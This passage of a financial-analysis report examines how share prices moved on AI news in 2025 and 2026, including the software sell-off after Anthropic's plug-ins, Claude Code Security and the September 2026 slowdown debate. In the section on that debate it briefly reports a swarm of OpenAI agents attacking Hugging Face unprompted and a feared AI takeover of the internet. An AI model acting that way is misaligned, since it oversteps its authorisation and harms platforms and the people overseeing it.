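Estimates of the total loss differ by a factor of seven because they cover different shares and different dates. Oninvest cites a Wall Street Journal estimate for the Tuesday alone. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) covers seven days. *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the largest estimate, from JPMorgan analysts.

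| Loss | Period | Shares counted | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | 3 February | Software, financial services and asset management | Reinicke and colleagues |
| $300 billion | 3 February | Two S&P indices of software, financial-data and stock-exchange companies | Wall Street Journal, via Oninvest |
| $611 billion | 2 to 6 February | 164 companies in software, financial services and asset management | Bloomberg |
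| $830 billion | 28 January to 4 February | S&P 500 software and services index | *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* |
| Almost $1 trillion | Seven days, reported on 5 February | Companies in a large iShares software fund | Ford and Reinicke |
| About $1 trillion | 28 January to 5 February | S&P 500 software and services index | Singh and Ahmed |
| About $2 trillion | From the peak, within 12 months | US software companies | JPMorgan, via Edwards |

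Edwards wrongly writes that the $2 trillion disappeared in one week. Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, wrongly spreads the one-day loss of $285 billion over five trading days and attributes it to legal-technology companies.

The trillion-dollar figures are the most misleading, because headlines present them as the effect of the plug-ins although they include losses from before the release. The $2 trillion loss that JPMorgan calculated was 34% of the peak value, so the companies it counted were worth about $5.9 trillion at the peak and $3.9 trillion afterwards. If the companies in the index were worth roughly $3.9 trillion, the index's losses on Tuesday and Wednesday were about $190 billion, and the other $640 billion of the $830 billion had been lost by Monday evening. Even at $6 trillion, the two days would account for less than $300 billion.

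Most of the loss before Anthropic released the plug-ins came from Microsoft, whose market value fell by $357 billion in a single day in late January. The company had reported slower growth in its cloud business, and investors worried about how much it was spending on AI.

### Fewer users, fewer subscriptions

Business software companies usually charge a subscription fee for each user. A customer with 1,000 users at $50 each a month pays $600,000 a year. If AI agents allow 700 people to do the same work, the bill drops to $420,000, even though the customer still likes the product and no competitor has offered a lower price. Reuters quoted a Schroders analyst on the day of the fall who gave this as a reason for the selling.

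Customers could also cancel the product altogether. CNN (2026) notes that companies that use AI to build their own tools may need fewer subscriptions to outside research and data services. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* describes a greater threat to Thomson Reuters's tools for automating legal work, which had become a main source of growth, than to its database.

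None of this had happened yet on a large scale. ServiceNow and Salesforce, two of the largest sellers of such software, had not missed their earnings forecasts or reported losing customers to AI. But investors had paid high prices for software companies because subscribers nearly always renewed, which made revenue look predictable for decades. When share prices depend on revenue that far ahead, a small doubt about it is enough to cause a large fall.

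Suppose next year's payout is safe, but in each year after that there is a chance h that AI makes the product worthless and the payouts stop for good. The expected payout then grows by a factor of (1 + g)(1 − h) a year, and the growth formula for a share becomes

P = D / (1 + r − (1 + g)(1 − h))

With r at 9% and g at 6%, as in the earlier example, a company with no such risk is worth 33.3 times next year's payout. If h is 1%, it is worth 24.6 times, or 26% less. An h of about 0.54%, or one chance in 185 each year, is enough to cause a 16% fall like that of Thomson Reuters.

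Analysts' forecasts fit this account. They expected profits at software and services companies in the S&P 500 to grow 19% in 2026, up from the 16% they had forecast a few months earlier. Yet Bloomberg reports that Salesforce shares had dropped to 14 times the next year's expected profit, against an average of 46 over the previous decade. If expected near-term profits rise and the share price still falls, investors must expect lower profits in later years or want a higher return for holding the shares.

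The software companies could adapt by charging for each completed task instead of each user, or by selling agents of their own, and they already hold their customers' data. But their early results with AI were mostly disappointing. Microsoft, for example, had hundreds of millions of users, but only 15 million paid for its Copilot assistant.

### Did the plug-ins cause it?

The plug-ins were a small product. Anthropic described them as a research preview, and the launch notice for the legal tool ran to four paragraphs. On its website, Anthropic told users to have a licensed attorney review everything the tool produced. Damien Behan, who runs innovation at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman that the legal plug-in was in effect a set of prompts that would work with any language model and were similar to ones law firms already used. Start-ups such as Harvey and Legora had been selling more complete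 legal tools for some time.

Investors may have learned more about Anthropic's plans than about its technology. Harvey and Legora build their products on models from companies like Anthropic, which was now offering a legal tool directly to customers. If Anthropic could make a legal tool with a few files of instructions, it could make similar tools for other professions. KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader made this point to clients, naming sales, marketing and finance as possible next targets. Even a small product can therefore be important news, but the price move then measures investors' guesses about what Anthropic will do next much more than the plug-ins themselves.

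The delay is harder to explain, because the announcement was public on Friday but the heavy selling came two trading days later. As with DeepSeek, attention probably matters more than the date of release. But a delay also gives other news time to affect prices. Fortune (2026) attributes the fall to a recent earnings call at which executives of the data-analysis company Palantir said that AI was now good enough at writing and managing business software to make many providers irrelevant. National Bank of Canada cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190 that week. PayPal's poor results weighed on the Nasdaq on Tuesday, and the advertising group Publicis fell 9% after its own results.

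Palantir's argument was about business software in general, so it should have hurt companies like Salesforce most. But Salesforce lost nearly 7%, less than half as much as Thomson Reuters. The worst falls, in four countries, were at companies with large legal businesses, and the legal publishers RELX and Wolters Kluwer were among the first to drop. News about a legal tool explains that pattern best, so the plug-ins probably caused most of the legal companies' losses on 3 February.

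The case that the plug-ins caused the fall is much weaker for software as a whole. The iShares software fund lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, and then 12% in the first four trading days of February. Microsoft reported its results in January, and the German software company SAP fell 15% and ServiceNow 10% after reporting theirs. Anthropic also released Cowork itself that month. Bloomberg says the release sent software shares tumbling, but Goodman says it did not rattle the markets. Thomson Reuters shares had already lost about 22% in 2025, and figures Reuters gave on 3 February imply a further 18% fall between New Year and the day before the sell-off.

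Markets were also unsettled for reasons unrelated to AI. On the Friday of the release, President Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to lead the US central bank, and gold fell 11.4% and silver 31.4% (Choe, 2026, *Kevin Warsh's Fed nod sends gold plunging and chops 31.4% off silver*). Higher interest rates would hurt software shares more than most, because so much of their value depends on profits expected far in the future. But the ten-year government bond yield rose by only one basis point that day, from 4.24% to 4.25%, and Amundi, a European asset manager, reports that US yields fell the following week. The nomination is therefore unlikely to have hurt software shares much through interest rates.

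Forced selling is a more plausible contributor. Investors who had borrowed to buy silver or bitcoin, which fell 13% on the Thursday, may have had to sell other assets to repay their loans. Hedge funds had been cutting their holdings of software shares since the start of the year, and by 3 February their net exposure was under 3%, a record low. There was also a lot of short selling, in which an investor sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Short positions equalled 19% of the iShares fund's available shares, according to Reuters' *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026). But investors have to buy shares to close a short position, so a general rush to close positions would have raised some software prices.

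Energy, materials, consumer staples and industrial companies had each gained at least 10% since late October, so investors weren't leaving the stock market altogether. Software trailed the S&P 500 by nearly 24 percentage points over three months. *AI, Fed, Metals* (2026), from the French bank Indosuez, notes that far more shares than usual were making very large one-day moves in those weeks. That makes any single fall less remarkable than in a quiet month.

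The fall in chip companies' shares is the best evidence that some of the selling was due to nervousness. If agents take over the work of business software, they will need chips to run on, but Nvidia fell 2.8% on Tuesday. Gupta, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, calls this "broken logic" and concludes that investors were selling indiscriminately. But some of the later losses had separate causes. After the close on Wednesday, Alphabet raised its plans for AI spending and the chip designer Arm gave a weak revenue forecast, and shares in both companies fell.

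A fair estimate of the plug-ins' effect would therefore be the $285 billion lost on 3 February, minus something for the market's fall and the day's other news. Adding a little for Wednesday and Thursday might be justified, but the total would still be far below $1 trillion.

### Claude Code Security

Seventeen days after the Tuesday sell-off, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, another product that threatened existing software companies. It searches a program's code for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Older scanners compare code with a list of known patterns, while Anthropic's tool traces how the parts of a program interact and how data moves between them. It then ranks the flaws it finds and suggests repairs for a person to approve.

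This time, security shares began to fall within minutes of Anthropic announcing the tool at 1 pm New York time on Friday 20 February, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). CrowdStrike closed almost 8% lower and Cloudflare just over 8% lower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). JFrog, whose products help companies manage and secure the software they build, lost nearly 25%, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*.

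Investors sold soon after the news, so the cause is much clearer than it was for the plug-ins. They had also just seen a similar case and knew what to look for, as they did when Kimi K3 came out after DeepSeek. The large fall in JFrog's shares also makes sense, because the company's business is close to what the tool does.

The losses at other security companies are harder to justify. CrowdStrike mainly sells software that detects attacks on computers in use, and a tool that checks source code doesn't replace it. Analysts at Barclays said the sell-off seemed "incongruent" and they did not see the tool as a competitor to any company they covered, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). OpenAI had introduced Aardvark, with many of the same abilities, four months earlier, so the existence of such a tool was not new information,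 although Anthropic's release of one three weeks after the plug-ins might have been.

The effect on the whole industry was smaller than these examples suggest. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund of security companies, fell by as much as 3.8% during the day, taking its loss for the year to 14%, according to Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'* (2026). It must already have been down by more than 10% before the announcement.

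Selling continued on Monday 23 February, when CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each fell around 11%. That day is much less useful as evidence than Friday afternoon, because investors were also reacting to IBM's steep fall and to a widely read Citrini Research scenario of an AI-driven economic crisis.

### A small event study of the same weeks

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) applied the event-study method to related news from Anthropic about using agents to modernise old code. Many banks and insurers still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960, and pay service companies to maintain them. If agents can rewrite this code cheaply, the service companies should lose revenue and the banks should save money.

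Gong sorted 31 companies into three groups: eight service vendors, including IBM and Accenture; 16 banks, insurers and payment companies; and seven large software or cloud companies as a comparison group. The comparison group's average return served as the market benchmark. The main event date was 24 February 2026, and the main window ran from the day before to the day after.

Over those three days, the vendors' abnormal returns averaged −6.39%, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 1.40 percentage points. Returns for the banks, insurers and payment companies, which ought to have gained, averaged −2.61% on the same measure. Gong interprets the vendors' larger loss as a sign that investors distinguish between business models, but describes the exercise as exploratory.

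About 5.5 points of the vendors' 6.4-point loss came on 23 February, the day of the Citrini scenario and IBM's fall. If the window starts on 24 February instead, the vendors' abnormal return is only −0.92%, and the financial companies' is slightly positive. Vendors did worst in every window, as Gong points out, but their loss is about seven times larger when the window includes 23 February.

The study has other weaknesses. Gong focused on 24 February partly because that event produced the clearest differences between companies, which made a strong result more likely. The benchmark includes Salesforce, ServiceNow, Adobe and Intuit, whose shares were also moving on news about AI. If they fell because of the same announcement, the method would understate the vendors' loss. The reported uncertainty is probably too small, since eight similar companies on the same days don't provide eight independent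 observations. A separate regression comparing individual companies puts the vendors 2.6 points below the others, with a t-statistic of −1.95, just short of the usual standard for significance. How often a company's filings mentioned old systems had no clear effect.

The study's first event is an Anthropic webinar on 27 January, after which the vendors lost 2.2% relative to the benchmark. The study doesn't test the Cowork plug-ins, which were released three days after the webinar. It gives some support to the idea that news about agents hurts companies that sell the work agents can do, but it can't show how much.

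### Was it an overreaction?

Many analysts thought at the time that the fall in software shares was excessive. JPMorgan's team argued that prices reflected worst-case scenarios unlikely to come true within three to six months, because customers had multi-year contracts and would find it costly to switch. The research firm Gartner wrote that Cowork and its plug-ins could disrupt individual tasks but would not replace the software that runs a company's critical operations.

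These arguments are reasonable about 2026, but most of a software company's value comes from much later years. Contracts that last a few years delay the loss of customers but don't prevent it. Michael Kennedy, who leads legal-technology research at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, said the sell-off was probably more a bet against future growth than against the publishers' survival. A fall of 14% or 16% is about right for such a bet.

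The earlier prices may also have been too high. *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout happened* (Pringle, 2026) quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who said that as recently as October investors had priced shares as if almost every technology company would win from AI. Since they can't all win, some shares had to fall. But Reid thought the later selling in older industries was overdone.

Most of the hardest-hit companies made back part of their losses on Wednesday 4 February, according to Zahn. Several of them rose on 24 February after Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce, at an event where the head of Thomson Reuters took part in a customer panel. LexisNexis announced the same day that it was adding Anthropic's legal plug-in to its own AI product. Thomson Reuters shares rose 11%, RELX 5.5%, and DocuSign and LegalZoom more than 2%, though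 they remained below their prices before the sell-off.

By the time of this rebound, investors had learned that Anthropic wanted at least some of these companies as partners, so the rebound doesn't show that the original fall was a mistake. It does strengthen the evidence linking Anthropic to the legal publishers' losses, because their shares recovered when the threat of direct competition eased.

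Good earnings helped the shares much less. Thomson Reuters reported results in line with forecasts on 5 February, raised its dividend and said it was already benefiting from AI, but its shares fell another 5.6% that day. Goldman Sachs strategist Ben Snider said near-term results would often not be enough to disprove the long-term risk. The formula above shows why. A company with a 1% chance each year of losing its business to AI has about a 90% chance of avoiding that loss for the next ten years, so investors should expect several good quarters even if they were right to cut the share price by 25%.

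## News of slower progress: August 2025 and September 2026

If investors sold software shares in February 2026 because AI agents were improving fast, news of slower progress should raise the shares of software companies and lower those of chip companies. Such news is rare. Apart from model releases that led forecasters to expect general AI later, there are two main cases. In August 2025, investors read several reports that AI was disappointing its users. In September 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories said they wanted to slow down.

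### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It beat earlier models on most tests, but many users had expected a much bigger improvement, and some asked for the previous model back. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and he compared the mood to the dot-com bubble. On 18 August Fortune publicised a report from a research project at MIT. *The GenAI Divide* found that about 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots had produced no measurable return.

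Shares fell the next day, Tuesday 19 August. Nvidia lost 3.5%, Palantir 9.4% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.5%.

GPT-5 is the least likely cause of the three. Users were complaining within a day of the release, yet the Nasdaq set several record highs over the following week. Altman's remark had been public since Friday, and the index hardly moved on Monday. The MIT report fits the timing best, though its evidence was weaker than the headline implied. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers and reviewed about 300 public projects. They found that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot did so. About 40% of organisations had deployed general chatbots.

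Nvidia's fall was not unusual for the share. The S&P 500 lost 0.6% that day, so Nvidia's abnormal return was about −2.4%, using the same b of 1.93 as in the DeepSeek calculation. Palantir's fall was much larger but had another possible cause. Citron Research, a firm that bets against shares, had just argued that Palantir was far too expensive, and the price had been falling for a week.

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also fell, by between 1% and about 2%. These companies had spent the most on AI, so investors may have sold their shares because they doubted that AI would be profitable. Or investors may simply have been nervous, because Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, was due to give an important speech on Friday.

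Powell hinted at lower interest rates in that speech, and the Nasdaq rose 1.9%. By 26 August Nvidia was within 0.2% of its price before the fall, and two days later the Nasdaq was above its own level before the fall. Palantir took about a month to recover. News about interest rates started the recovery, so it doesn't show that investors had changed their minds about the MIT report.

### The call to slow down

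On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay saying that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

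The essay proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

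Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Altman then added that pacing did not mean stopping, and that no company announced a change to its plans. So no company had cancelled an order for chips when markets opened on Monday, and investors were reacting to a higher chance that one would. Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, said people were asking whether companies would cut their capital spending or slow its growth for the sake of safety.

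### Who fell and who rose on 14 September

The selling began in Asia. South Korea's main index dropped 3.3% because shares in the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). In New York, Nvidia fell 3.4%, losing about $177 billion in market value, and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, fell 7.3% (郑, 2026, *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*). The Philadelphia semiconductor index, the main index of US-listed chip shares, lost 5.9% (정, 2026, *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑*).

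The wider market fell only slightly, with the Nasdaq Composite down 0.6% and the S&P 500 down 0.5%, and more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that several large buyers of Nvidia's chips were up during the morning. Cybersecurity companies gained the most that day, with Zscaler up 16.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge Monday as chip names take a beating* (2026).

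| Type of company | Moves on 14 September 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia −3.4%, AMD −4.4%, Broadcom −4.8%, Micron −5.3% | 郑 |
| Other chip and data-centre suppliers | Arm −9.3%, Hewlett Packard Enterprise −10.5%, Coherent −12.5% | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Chip buyers (morning prices) | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta +1.4%, Amazon −1.6% | Roytburg |
| Software | Autodesk +7.8%, Intuit +5.5%, Adobe +5.3% | Choe |
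| Security | SailPoint +15.3%, CrowdStrike +13.9%, Palo Alto Networks +13.1%, Okta +12.0% | 정 |

The chip buyers' gains probably lasted until the close. Communication services, the S&P 500 sector that contains Alphabet and Meta, ended the day 2.8% higher, while technology lost 1.7%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). But Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had been slightly down before New York opened, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Investors seem to have first sold anything connected with AI and only later considered which companies a slowdown would hurt.

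### Why a slowdown could help the companies that buy chips

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. As long as AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and collect the income from what they have already built. Luria compared this with Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged because it kept using the ones it had.

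Suppose a cloud company takes in $200 billion a year from its operations and spends $150 billion of it on data centres, leaving $50 billion. If it cuts that spending by a fifth, it has $80 billion left, or 60% more. Its shares can rise as a result, but they should rise by much less than 60% because the company will probably grow more slowly in later years. Its suppliers lose $30 billion of sales and get nothing in return.

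Investors who sold Nvidia and bought Alphabet on the same morning probably expected companies to spend less on chips. General pessimism would have pushed both stocks down. In August 2025, shares of chip buyers and chip sellers fell together. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, when war news and earnings were also weighing on markets, Alphabet and Meta fell even further than Nvidia.

Another analyst, Dan Ives, also liked Meta, but because a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta and other developers time to catch up. He didn't expect spending on AI to fall, and noted that Chinese companies weren't slowing down. Time to catch up could explain Meta's gain, but it can't explain why chip shares fell so much, so Luria's account fits the day's price moves better. Amazon's loss counts against that account, because Amazon is one of the largest buyers of chips and by Luria's reasoning should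 have gained.

The rise in software shares also fits a slowdown. Choe notes that several of the shares that rose had earlier fallen sharply on fears of competition from AI. If investors lower their estimate of the chance that AI makes a company's product worthless, from 1% a year to 0.8%, the share price in the previous section's formula rises by 5.5%, which happens to equal Intuit's gain that day.

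The large rise in security shares is harder to explain. The investment bank Evercore ISI expected demand for security and monitoring to continue even if model development slowed. Amodei's warning about swarms of agents might also have persuaded investors that companies would buy more protection. Or investors may have thought that Anthropic would be slower to compete with security companies, whose shares had dropped in February when it released Claude Code Security. The price moves are consistent with all three explanations, and only the last one depends on slower progress.

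A large fund of software and security shares beat a large fund of chip shares by 10.7 percentage points, a one-day record. Some of that gap may have come from investors closing old bets. If many of the investors who were betting against software in February still were in September, and also owned chip shares, closing both positions would push software shares up and chip shares down. The essay could have set off such trades, but their size would then be weak evidence of how likely investors thought a slowdown was.

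### Interest rates, oil and OpenAI's listing

Monday's other news was mostly bad. The yield on the ten-year US government bond briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Brent crude oil came close to $110 a barrel in the morning, after an attack shut an important Saudi pipeline. Xinhua reported that traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise on Wednesday at 88%. Data released the previous Friday had shown high inflation.

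These would be serious rivals to the slowdown as an explanation if all shares had fallen, but software shares rose. The ten-year yield ended the day at 4.98%, only two basis points higher than late on Friday. In the growth formula with r at 9% and g at 6%, adding 0.02 points to r lowers the price by about 0.7%, and it would lower the price of a fast-growing software company by about the same amount. Oil ended the day just 1% higher. Investors had already had all of Friday to react to the inflation report, and share prices already mostly reflected a rate rise that investors thought 88% likely. Together these factors might account for the small fall in the S&P 500, but not for the gap between Nvidia and Alphabet, let alone the one between Coherent and Zscaler.

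SoftBank's 10.7% fall is a less reliable measure of how investors saw the slowdown. In an interview published the same Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. SoftBank would therefore have to wait longer to turn its stake into cash, which would hurt it even if AI progressed at full speed. The effects of the two pieces of news are hard to separate because Altman gave safety as the reason for delaying the share sale.

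The biggest problem for the slowdown explanation is that most of Nvidia's fall came the week before, when nobody could yet trade on the essay. Nvidia was worth $5.55 trillion on 4 September and lost 8.3% over the next five trading days, ending on Monday 14 September, according to 郑. Taking out Monday's fall of 3.4%, or $177 billion, leaves a fall of about 5%, or about $290 billion, over the first four days.

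Nvidia's and Meta's shares had also begun to diverge before the essay. Tiarsmith reports that by Monday morning Meta was up 7.1% over a week, and only about 1.4 points of that came on Monday. So investors were already moving from chip sellers to at least one chip buyer.

Some of Nvidia's fall that week may have been an early reaction to the same debate. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that week and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. These posts spread widely and prompted the heads of the companies to respond. If investors began to expect a slowdown then, measuring price changes from Monday misses part of the effect. But Choe says AI shares had been under pressure for some time because investors worried that prices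 had risen too far, which would explain Nvidia's fall just as well.

### How much of Nvidia's fall was due to the essay

With b at 1.93, the S&P 500's 0.48% fall predicts a 0.9% loss for Nvidia, so the abnormal return was about −2.4%. Excluding Nvidia from the index would make it closer to −3%. The loss specific to Nvidia was therefore roughly $130 billion to $160 billion. If the share's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 2%, it would fall this far below its predicted return on roughly one day in ten even without special news. Nvidia's fall alone is therefore weak evidence that news of a slowdown moved prices. The case for that rests on the pattern across many companies.

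A small fall makes sense given how little had been decided. If a binding slowdown would make Nvidia worth 30% less, a 3% fall means that investors raised their estimate of its probability by ten percentage points. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since no laboratory had announced a halt to training. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, didn't expect a massive slowdown either, and pointed out that leading laboratories had only recently ordered large amounts of new infrastructure, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). He still called the debate a considerable new risk for chip companies, because their share prices already assumed that data centre construction would go very well.

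President Trump made a binding slowdown less likely the same day by writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Nasdaq recovered from an early loss of 1.3% to close down 0.6%, though falling oil prices probably also helped.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

In August 2026, a month before the essay, OpenAI suspended the training of its frontier models for two weeks because the models were improving faster than its safety systems. The Chinese business outlet 郑 writes for reported the pause on 19 August. If investors feared slower progress, the news should have lowered Nvidia's share price.

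By 25 August the same outlet was reporting that Nvidia had fallen for seven trading days in a row, which it linked to worries ahead of the company's quarterly results. The slide therefore began on about 14 August, well before the report of the pause. The pause may have made the later losses worse, but nobody can tell from the dates alone. Nvidia then rose 8.7% on 27 August after a strong revenue forecast, which hid any effect of the pause.

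OpenAI's pause might have mattered less to investors than Amodei's essay because it involved only one company and lasted two weeks, about 4% of a year. OpenAI also still needed its chips to serve customers, and it had said in advance when the pause would end. Amodei was calling for limits on the whole industry, with no end date.

### The recovery

AI shares were steadier on Tuesday 15 September, and the US central bank raised interest rates on Wednesday as expected. On Thursday the Nasdaq closed at 26,418, according to 金融界's *美股收涨，半导体板块暴力反弹* (2026). This was above its close of 26,333 on the Friday before the essay, so it had made up its loss within four trading days.

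The rebound had little to do with the slowdown debate. 金融界 attributes it to the central bank's unanimous vote, cheaper oil and a fall in the ten-year yield to about 4.93%. The chip index rose 3.1% that day, partly because Intel's chief executive said the company could supply only half the processors its customers wanted. That is evidence of strong demand for chips, but AI companies could still agree to buy fewer later.

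Chip shares took longer to recover than the Nasdaq, though the available figures allow only a rough estimate of how long. The PHLX Semiconductor Index stood at 11,410 during trading on 16 September, up 2% on the day, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨2%，英伟达股价上涨2.11%* (2026), so it must have closed at about 11,190 on Tuesday. If it hardly moved on Tuesday, its level before the essay was about 11,880. By 6 October it had reached 13,218, 11% above that estimate, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). It would still have been below its pre-essay level then only if it had lost more than about 10% on Tuesday. Nvidia was worth $5.08 trillion after the fall and close to $6 trillion in early October.

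By then it was clearer that no binding slowdown was coming soon. On 30 September European chip shares extended their recovery as Trump said he would rely on AI companies to control themselves, according to dpa-AFX's *AKTIEN IM FOKUS* (2026). This is the best sign that fear of regulation had been holding the shares down, but the index rose 18% in three weeks, far more than was needed to reverse a 6% loss, so the rise must have had other causes as well.

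The chip index then gave up these gains, falling on each of the next eight trading days. It lost 15.7% in total, more than two and a half times its loss on the Monday after Amodei's essay. By 16 October it was back down to 11,137, slightly below its level just after the essay. In *AI stocks rally ahead of Meta earnings*, Ruberry (2026) attributes the last week of the slide to fears that the AI boom could not be sustained.

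## Share prices averaged over many model releases

Famous cases such as DeepSeek's R1 overstate the typical reaction, because people remember them for the price moves. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* counts 65 notable model releases between March 2024 and March 2026, and some of them would have coincided with large price moves by chance. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 3%, the standard deviation of its three-day returns is about 5.2%. Among 65 such three-day returns, the largest move up or down is typically around 13%, even if no release had any effect. Nvidia's 17% fall in a single day is too large to explain this way, but chance could explain many of the smaller moves that commentators have blamed on a release.

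Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the dates or the companies first and looking at prices afterwards.

### ChatGPT and the work that companies do

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, averaged over companies instead of dates. They tested whether shares did better after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 at companies whose employees do work it can help with.

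They started from O*NET, a US government database that lists about 22 tasks for each occupation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored all 19,265 tasks. A task counted as exposed if a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Exposure was direct if the chat program could already do this, and indirect if someone would first have to build further software. In the paper's later version, 14% of tasks are directly exposed and 22% indirectly, according to *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova.

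To calculate each company's exposure from the exposure of its jobs, the paper uses millions of online profiles, such as LinkedIn pages, to estimate how many people the company employs in each job. If half of a company's staff have jobs that are 60% exposed and the other half have jobs that are 10% exposed, the company's exposure is 35%. The latest revision, from January 2026 according to the research catalogue Empirical Economics of AI, covers 2,518 companies.

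Eisfeldt and colleagues then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth. Buying the first group and betting against the second would have earned an investor 5% in the two weeks after the launch. Mirova puts the gap at 0.45% a day, or 0.35% after adjusting for five common influences on returns, such as company size and profitability. In the paper's first version, the total gap had grown to over 9% by the end of March 2023.

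The gap was about as large when the researchers compared companies within the same industry, so technology shares beating the rest doesn't fully explain it. More exposed companies did better than less exposed ones in finance and manufacturing, but worse in real estate and rental, and about the same in mining and construction. The researchers suggest that in industries where more exposed companies did worse, new competitors using AI might displace them.

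Exposure here is based on employees' tasks, so it captures how much labour a company could save with AI but not whether AI threatens demand for what it sells. IBM ranked first among the largest US companies in the 2023 version, which suggested that it could save a lot of labour. But in February 2026, investors sold IBM shares because AI agents might do the work its customers pay for.

The study measures all the companies around a single date, a weakness that adding more companies would not fix. If other news in those two weeks favoured companies with many office workers, such as a change in expected interest rates, it would have produced the same gap. The choice of date also relies partly on hindsight, since ChatGPT became famous only after its launch. However, later data on hiring and profits support the idea that exposed companies replaced some labour with AI, so investors may have been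 right about who would gain.

### Companies whose shares move with AI use

In the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight Two* (2026), Schubert distinguishes between exposure (work that AI could do), adoption (work that people use AI for), and economic value. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* starts from adoption, using data on 380 trillion tokens that customers bought through the marketplace OpenRouter from January 2024 to April 2026. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use.

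The researchers combine the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into a single index of AI use. They then estimate how each company's shares respond to it:

R = a + k × (growth in AI use) + b × market return + unexplained part

R is the share's return that week and k is its sensitivity to AI use, after removing the market's move. A company with a high k has tended to rise in weeks when AI use grew unusually fast. Every week the researchers re-estimate k from the latest 13 weeks and sort all US shares by k into fifths of about 680 companies each.

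The groups don't look like a list of AI companies. Among members of the S&P 500, the advertising-software company AppLovin has the highest average sensitivity and the vaccine maker Moderna the lowest. The travel company Expedia is near the top, and AMD, which sells AI chips, is near the bottom. The average for technology companies is close to zero.

Luck must account for much of how the shares were sorted into fifths. Shares in the highest and lowest fifths have weekly returns with a standard deviation of about 8%, so with only 13 weeks of data, the estimated response to a typical jump in AI use has a standard error of roughly two percentage points. That is large relative to the average estimated responses in those two groups, which are +2.9 and −3.4 points. But random sorting would make the two groups perform alike, so it would hide a real gap between them rather than create a false one.

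The table gives the average gap in return between the most and least sensitive fifths over the three days from the day before a release to the day after. The numbers in brackets are t-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error). By convention, a t-statistic above about 2 means the result is unlikely to be luck.

| Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13% (2.59) | 0.46% (1.49) |
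| Market | 1.09% (2.21) | 0.29% (0.86) |
| Five common factors | 0.80% (1.86) | 0.07% (0.28) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.61% (1.62) | 0.28% (1.19) |

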